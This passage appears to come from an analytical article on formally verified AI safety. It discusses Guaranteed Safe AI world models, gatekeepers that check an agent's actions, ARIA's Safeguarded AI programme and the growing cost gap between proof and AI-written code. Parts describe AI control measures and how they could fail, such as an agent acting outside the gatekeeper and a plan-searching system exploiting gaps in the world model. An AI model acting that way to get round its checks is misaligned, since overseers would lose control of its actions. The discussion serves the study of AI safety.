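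Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for passing the model's uncertainty on to the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the world model is wrong at any step is at most ε, given that it has been right so far. If the system is proved safe in the model, then it stays safe in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least:

```
(1 - ε)^n
```

If the reservoir model is wrong in one hour out of 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 42% chance of staying safe over a year of 8,760 hours. For a 99% guarantee, the model could be wrong only about once a century. The reservoir may be much safer than this, because a wrong prediction doesn't always cause an accident. ε has to come from measurements and judgement, not from the formula.

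The AI system can also make ε larger. A model may be accurate in nearly all the situations engineers have observed, but a system that searches for unusual plans will tend to find the exceptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong with each system.

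A proof about the reservoir is worth having because its assumption about rain is short and anyone can compare it with the records. Proving something about an arbitrary DNA sequence would add very little, since nearly all the uncertainty is in the model.

The proponents also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan that might work. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that nobody can inspect.

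### Unknown starting points and conservative limits

Even a perfect model needs to start from the current state of the world. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't provide.

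Their answer is to use conservative limits that cover everything that might happen, so the proof doesn't have to predict what people want or where they will go. For example, a household robot moving at one metre per second might be able to brake to a stop in half a second, covering 25 centimetres. If nobody moves faster than three metres per second, a person can cover at most 1.5 metres in that time. A robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.75 metres will therefore stop before they can touch.

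The speed limit still has to be right, and people can run faster than that. Allowing for a world-class sprinter at 12.5 metres per second increases the distance to 6.5 metres. A limit that cautious would make the robot useless in a normal home, because it would hardly ever move.

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the discussion, one sceptic called it "risible" to claim that conservative models can be both sound and informative. Another comment asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. This is a serious problem for AI systems that talk to people, because a model that allows every possible reaction to a sentence includes harmful ones, so the verifier could not approve the system saying anything.

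Engineers can sometimes change the situation to fit the model used in a proof. In a factory, they can put a robot behind a fence and cut its power whenever the gate opens. The model then doesn't need to include people, though someone has to prove or test that the switch works. Omohundro argues similarly that software builders can choose designs that are easy to verify. This approach works well in narrow domains, but a chatbot can't be separated from its users.

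Dalrymple and colleagues also want systems to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and, if they find any, switch to a safe backup. The same sceptic objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, so it makes sense to keep checking the model. In the reservoir example, a rise of more than a metre in an hour with the pump off would be an obvious warning.

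### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will help rivals cooperate by letting them check each other's systems without having to trust each other. Dickson replies that a buyer can check a proof about a DNA machine but can't easily check that the physical machine matches it, since the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Checking is harder still with a chatbot, because the user can't see the machine it runs on.

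Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. They also point to secure areas in existing commercial chips, including Intel's SGX. Such hardware can produce a signed statement of what program it is running, so a remote user can compare the program with the proof. But in 2018 researchers used Foreshadow, an attack related to Meltdown, to extract the keys SGX used for signing, which would let anyone who had them forge such statements.

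AI can make it cheaper to prove a chip's design secure. Someone still has to inspect the factory and the finished chip.

### Verified tools and other safety work

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a program that tests software against stated properties, and he wants verification to be part of a wider set of safety measures. He objects to treating verified tools as a substitute for the other measures.

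One version of that idea is to build only narrow, verified software instead of general AI. He expects such software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies would keep using neural networks and still face their risks.

He also doubts that AI will remain a tool that only answers questions. A user can easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending each answer to a robot.

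A gatekeeper answers part of this objection. It lets people keep the neural network, and it can check every action as the system runs. But it needs a rule for each kind of action, and the agent must have no way to act without going through the gatekeeper. Some rules are also hard to write. A rule against persuading someone else to spend money, for example, is harder to write than a rule against spending more than $100.

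The proponents largely agree with him that other work is needed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining their approach with testing and other safeguards, and they expect narrow successes, such as better cybersecurity, to be useful even if their more ambitious plans fail.

### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson predicted that AI would help find proofs long before it helped much with modelling the world. The results of 2026 support the first half of that prediction, and they weaken any argument that verified software must remain too expensive for most uses. Agents can prove that a gatekeeper, a sandbox or a DNA machine's control program is correct, and can repair the proof when the code changes.

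Making proofs easier to produce can also help a little with world models. Engineers often simplify a model to keep the proof manageable, and a simpler model may need wider safety margins. If they could handle longer proofs, they could describe the robot's brakes and sensors in more detail and let the robot come closer to people.

But a proof can't establish how much rain will fall on the reservoir. That takes measurements, and even long records may not include the worst storm. AI could improve the forecasts, or help explain the biology behind an unfamiliar DNA sequence, but those would be advances in weather science and biology, not in proof. Deciding how much risk is acceptable and getting every chip maker to follow the same rules aren't proof problems either.

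### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA said the original aim was to use advanced AI to build a gatekeeper that would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme's three parts were mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials.

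The machine learning part ended before its main phase began. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the AI capabilities the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of those capabilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants, so the agency stopped the competition.

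The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had received ARIA funding to work on quantitative safety guarantees. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA later let the existing projects finish but cancelled the planned second phase and moved its main focus to cybersecurity.

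According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that developers might not make the riskiest AI systems openly available, but this turned out to be wrong. A gatekeeper at one company offers little protection if people can get a similar model elsewhere that has no gatekeeper.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI. ARIA had already decided to move the £18 million to the mathematical tools, which include a common language for world models and a database that can reject theorems without a valid proof. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory.

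If proofs become easier to produce, cybersecurity is a good place to use them, because much of what has to be modeled is already software. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that AI helps attackers and defenders find bugs about equally, but that defenders also need time to install the fixes. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs in advance. She accepts that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard.

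ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for further proposals, ARIA asks teams to state which attacks their proofs cover and what those proofs assume. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break each system they produce. The new awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

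In early December 2026, ARIA's account of the programme described these projects but no finished system with a stated guarantee. The neural controllers in the 2025 verification competition come closer to the complete framework. Their world model is a set of equations for how the controlled system moves, and their specification forbids unsafe states. But these controllers are tiny, and their guarantees hold only as far as the equations match the real machine.

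## Whether proof is catching up with programming

AI agents have made both proofs and code much quicker to write, so whether the gap is closing depends on which is growing faster.

### Effort per thousand lines

The seL4 and xv6 proofs give the clearest comparison of human effort. The seL4 figure below covers specifications, proofs and tools, but not building the kernel. For xv6, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports 102 elapsed days but no working hours, so the xv6 figure is an estimate based on the paper's two authors working full time.

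| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 20.5 | 0.56 |
| Lines of code | 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Person-years per thousand lines | 2.4 | 0.08 |

On these figures, a line of seL4 took 28 times as much work to prove as a line of xv6.

The two researchers plausibly worked full time, since together they typed about 59 prompts a day, and at least one agent was running for about 12 hours a day on average. They may have worked weekends too. If they worked all 102 days, and a working year is 220 days, their effort comes to 0.93 person-years. Using that figure and leaving out the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on general tools reduces the factor from 28 to slightly under ten.

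Leaving out the tools may be fairer, because the xv6 team already had Iris, an established framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and the official RISC-V processor model. Kaashoek had also co-written xv6, and he and Zeldovich had worked on verified file systems for years.

Neither theorem implies the other. seL4's theorem covers every system call, but only on a single core, and it assumes that no device writes to memory by itself. xv6's covers a more complicated machine but specifies the output of only a few commands.

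### How fast code is growing

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. For developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, output rose by these factors:

| Measure | Factor |
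|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Whether proof is catching up depends on which measure of programming output you use. A 10- to 28-fold improvement in proving is similar to the growth in lines of code, but far larger than the growth in releases. Many of the extra lines probably never reach users, and those lines don't need proofs.

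*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief ordered them in June 2025 to double their output. Ten months later, pull requests per developer had roughly doubled. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines in 2024 to 6.5 million in 2026, or roughly a million lines a year.

At the xv6 rate, one person can prove about 12,000 lines a year, so keeping up with this company would take more than 80 people. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. If there are 300, they could keep up with three or four companies like this one. At the seL4 rate, they could have kept up with about an eighth of one company's code. Most business code is probably easier to prove than a kernel, but it seldom has a specification.

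Speeding up only one stage of the work also has limited benefits. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simple version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is:

```
output = (0.5 * A^-3 + 0.5 * H^-3)^(-1/3)
```

A is what AI produces at one stage, H is the human effort at the next, and the elasticity determines the exponent of −3. If both A and H are 1, output is 1. Doubling A alone raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited A raises it only to 1.26. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for proofs, but if proof-writing and human decisions about what to prove combined in this way, unlimited AI proof-writing would increase the amount of verified software by only about a quarter. The xv6 team did far better than that, partly because agents also helped write the intermediate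 specifications, which reduced the human effort.

Human review is already falling behind. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load doubled, automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from the most automated contributors. The rate for those contributors was about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

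The number of known security flaws is rising too. In November 2026 the technology site Clubic reported, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's total had passed 100,000. AI also finds old flaws that people had missed, so the increase doesn't mean that software has become twice as bad. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws.

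### What share of software has a proof

No good figure exists for the share of widely used software with a machine-checked proof. Companies keep most of their code private, nobody maintains a register of proofs, and a "verified" product may have a proof for only a small part of it. The share also depends on what counts as a proof. Java checks a simple property of most programs before running them, so under a loose definition the share is already large.

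The share of all widely used code that has been proved functionally correct can only be estimated roughly, but it is almost certainly well below 1%. The major projects, such as seL4, CompCert and Project Everest (135,000 lines of C and assembly), add up to a few hundred thousand lines. Even if the true total were 2 million, that would be less than a third of the code at the company He and colleagues studied, and only 1% of the code in ten programs of 20 million lines each. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines each.

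The share of code that is proved is much higher when weighted by use, because browsers rely heavily on verified cryptography. Most people who browse the web probably run some proved code every day, inside much larger programs that nobody has proved.

### How past predictions turned out

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) wrote that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use the result in other work, and that nobody would do this with a long, tedious proof about a program. They described an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof, and the Japanese group backed down only after a third group confirmed the American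 result.

A proof checker can settle such a dispute without any readers, so nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof. De Millo and colleagues underestimated how much this would help, but their other objections have held up better. They expected constant change and complicated specifications to make verification hard to justify. As they pointed out, a child can understand the four-colour theorem, but a theorem about a real program tends to have many conditions and exceptions. Stating the xv6 theorem takes thousands of lines of definitions. Verification has also developed its own social process, in which outsiders examine the theorems and leave the proofs to the checker. This is how people found the faults in the proofs of libcrux and SP1.

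The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper at the time. In his later note on that reply, *Letter to the Editor*, he complains that the paper compared sensible engineering without verification to an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

Many optimists about proof were also wrong when they warned that large programs would be too unreliable without it. In 1996 Hoare asked why this hadn't happened. Part of his answer was that customers use a program in much the same ways every day, so early use exposes most of the bugs that matter. He imagined a mature system in which 100 new errors turn up each year, each of which would recur only once in 5,000 years. Such a system would contain about 500,000 errors. Fixing 100 a year would reduce the error rate by only a fifth in a thousand years, so Hoare thought it better to leave the errors alone.

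This reasoning works for errors that occur by chance, but attackers look for rare inputs on purpose, and AI has made that search much easier. VulnCheck's figure suggests that most flaws still do no harm, but it is hard to predict which ones will.

In *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), Hoare proposed a grand challenge for computer science: a compiler that proves programs correct before they run. He said such a challenge could take as much as a thousand person-years. To succeed, the compiler had to become a standard programming tool, check basic properties of millions of lines of open-source code, and lead to the removal of thousands of errors. In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (2005), he wrote that only fifteen years were left.

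By 2020 no such compiler was in general use. The fuzz-test proofs of 2026 achieve part of the goal, since they cover 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs. But specialists ran that project, and ordinary compilers still do nothing similar. Hoare's paper also listed a professional-level Go program as a challenge too difficult for the time, and AI met that challenge first.

Gernot Heiser wrote on microkerneldude in 2016 that he was confident verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within "a few years". The verified kernel seL4 had cost two to three times as much per line as Pistachio, a similar kernel without proofs. Heiser's team had since developed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the code is correct. Proving two operations of a file system written in Cogent took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with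 1.4 for seL4. However, the team's Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as their C equivalents.

By April 2025 Heiser was much less hopeful. He wrote on microkerneldude that he didn't expect anyone to verify a system really like seL4 at a significantly lower cost any time soon. The xv6 proof appeared 17 months later. xv6 is a different kind of kernel, but the drop in cost is far larger than he expected.

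Whether verified software now takes the same effort as ordinary software depends on whether people or agents write the code. A conventional kernel of seL4's size would take an estimated 4 person-years to write, or 0.46 person-years per thousand lines. Per line, the seL4 proof took five times that effort, but the xv6 proof took less than a fifth of it. If agents also cut the effort of writing the kernel to a tenth, a proof like xv6's would again take more effort than the code, nearly twice as much.

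In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in the foreseeable future. A year later, the cost of verification has fallen as he predicted. Apple and Microsoft have proved parts of their own cryptographic code correct, but there is little sign that ordinary development teams are doing anything similar. Kleppmann was too confident in proof checkers, calling it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past one. Less than eight months later, two checkers accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

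### Why demand has been weak

The only reason *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives for verified software still being rare is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. But even if proofs get cheaper, verified software will stay rare if the people who would pay for the proofs gain too little from them.

Kleppmann points out that for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs instead of the developer. Suppose a company sells a 10,000-line component whose bugs will probably cost the company $50,000 and its customers $1 million. Developing and proving the component at seL4's $362 per line would cost $3.6 million, which is more than the combined $1.05 million cost of the bugs.

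The xv6 proof was much cheaper. If each researcher cost $300,000 a year, it cost about $26 per line. That figure includes a total of $3,000 for AI subscriptions but not the rented computers. At that price, proving the component would cost $260,000. This would save the customers far more than it cost, but the company would still lose money unless customers paid extra or the law made it liable for their losses. Hoare observed in 1996 that error rates fall dramatically in any industry when the people who cause errors must pay for them.

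The subscription fees may also be lower than the actual cost of computing. The agents processed about 174 billion input tokens (small pieces of text), nearly all stored from earlier requests. Each ten cents charged per million tokens would add about $17,000 to the bill, or $2.60 per line.

Changing requirements are a further obstacle. Repairing the proofs after 25 updates to the xv6 code took only 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project. Changing the specifications was much slower, because many other proofs relied on them. While preparing the theorem about console output, the team repeatedly found that a system call's specification was too weak, strengthened it and tried again, and each round took about an hour. Companies often change what their software should do, so they would face this delay repeatedly.

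Experts are also still scarce. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark based on whole software projects, gives some idea of what agents can do. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, wrote the code and all the required proofs for 27 projects. It met 87% of the benchmark's individual specifications. The cost was $106 per completed project, including spending on failures. At medium effort, the model met 65% of the specifications but completed only two projects.

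The difference is so large because one missing proof leaves a project incomplete. If a project had 20 specifications and the agent's success on each was independent of the others, the agent would complete the project about once in 5,500 attempts with a 65% chance per specification, and about once in 16 with an 87% chance.

For a lot of software, testing is good enough. A study by He and colleagues found that the share of changes developers had to undo did not rise even as output doubled. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several marketplaces but no increase in total use, and few people would pay for proofs about an app that hardly anyone uses. Even software with a proof needs testing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that mattered.

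### Can proofs make AI coding faster?

Proofs could be more useful if they let AI agents optimise code aggressively. An agent could try many faster versions of a program and keep only those it can prove equivalent to a simple one. The simple version would serve as the specification, so nobody would have to write a separate one. Hoare suggested in 2003 that compilers would eventually use facts established by proofs to optimise programs.

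The xv6 kernel contains a good example of an optimisation that needs a proof. To find a process's position in a table, the kernel must divide a distance in bytes by 360, the size of each entry. Division is slow, so the compiler instead shifts the bits to divide by 8, then multiplies by a number that has the same effect as dividing by 45.

On an 8-bit machine, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256, that number is 165, because 45 × 165 = 7,425 leaves a remainder of 1. To divide 90 by 45, the machine calculates 90 × 165 = 14,850, which leaves 2, the right answer. But 91 × 165 = 15,015 leaves 167, which is wrong because the method works only for exact multiples of 45. The real calculation uses 64 bits, and the xv6 proof shows that it is correct because the distance is always a multiple of 360.

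In the past, the work of proving code correct held back optimisation. Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that the verified path for short messages in seL4 took 227 processor cycles, while their best unverified version took 188. They saw no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version, but small gains often didn't justify the effort. One change to the scheduler had taken nine person-months to prove. They also accepted a guaranteed limit of 481 microseconds on how long an interrupt might wait. They thought about 60 was possible without the proof, but the faster design would have required extra invariants that were hard to prove. If AI agents did the proofs, such improvements could become worthwhile.

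A proof can also give programmers the confidence to accept an unusual change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich weren't sure about their fix for a file-deletion bug because it handled files differently from the rest of the code. They added it to the main version of xv6 after proving the kernel correct with the fix in place.

The evidence that proofs speed up AI coding in general is much weaker. The xv6 project had no comparison team working without proofs, so it can't show how proofs affect the overall speed of development. A proof that two versions of a program are equivalent doesn't show which is faster, so someone still has to measure their speed. Nor does it show whether anyone wants a new feature, which is part of what reviewers decide. The benefit is therefore likely to be largest in code that runs very often and has a simple reference version, such as cryptography, compression and parts of operating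 systems.

### What to track

Some useful measures already have values, although several come from a single project:

| Quantity | Latest value | What would show progress |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort per thousand lines of kernel code | 0.08 person-years (xv6) | Similar figures from teams without verification experts |
| Largest operating system kernel proved | About 10,000 lines (seL4) | A proof for 100,000 lines or more |
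| Cost per completed project in *Vero* | $106 | A similar cost for larger projects |
| Open-source libraries with AI-written no-crash proofs | 123 | Maintainers who rerun the proofs for each release |
| Time to repair a proof after a code change | 35 minutes (median for xv6) | Similar times when the specification changes |
| The team's own definitions behind the main theorem | 4,627 lines (xv6) | Larger systems with no more definitions to check |
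| Share of new code changes that come with a checked proof | Unknown | A rising share at ordinary companies |

The last row would be the most informative because it directly compares the growth of proved code with the growth of all code. Large companies could count these changes in their own records, but they would have to report separately what each proof covers. Otherwise, readers could mistake thousands of proofs that a program doesn't crash for proofs that it does what its users need.

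Comparing how often serious flaws turn up in proved components and in similar unproved ones would be a better measure of whether proof is catching up than total lines of proof or the number of recorded vulnerabilities, neither of which is a good guide. But nobody has collected these flaw rates across the industry.
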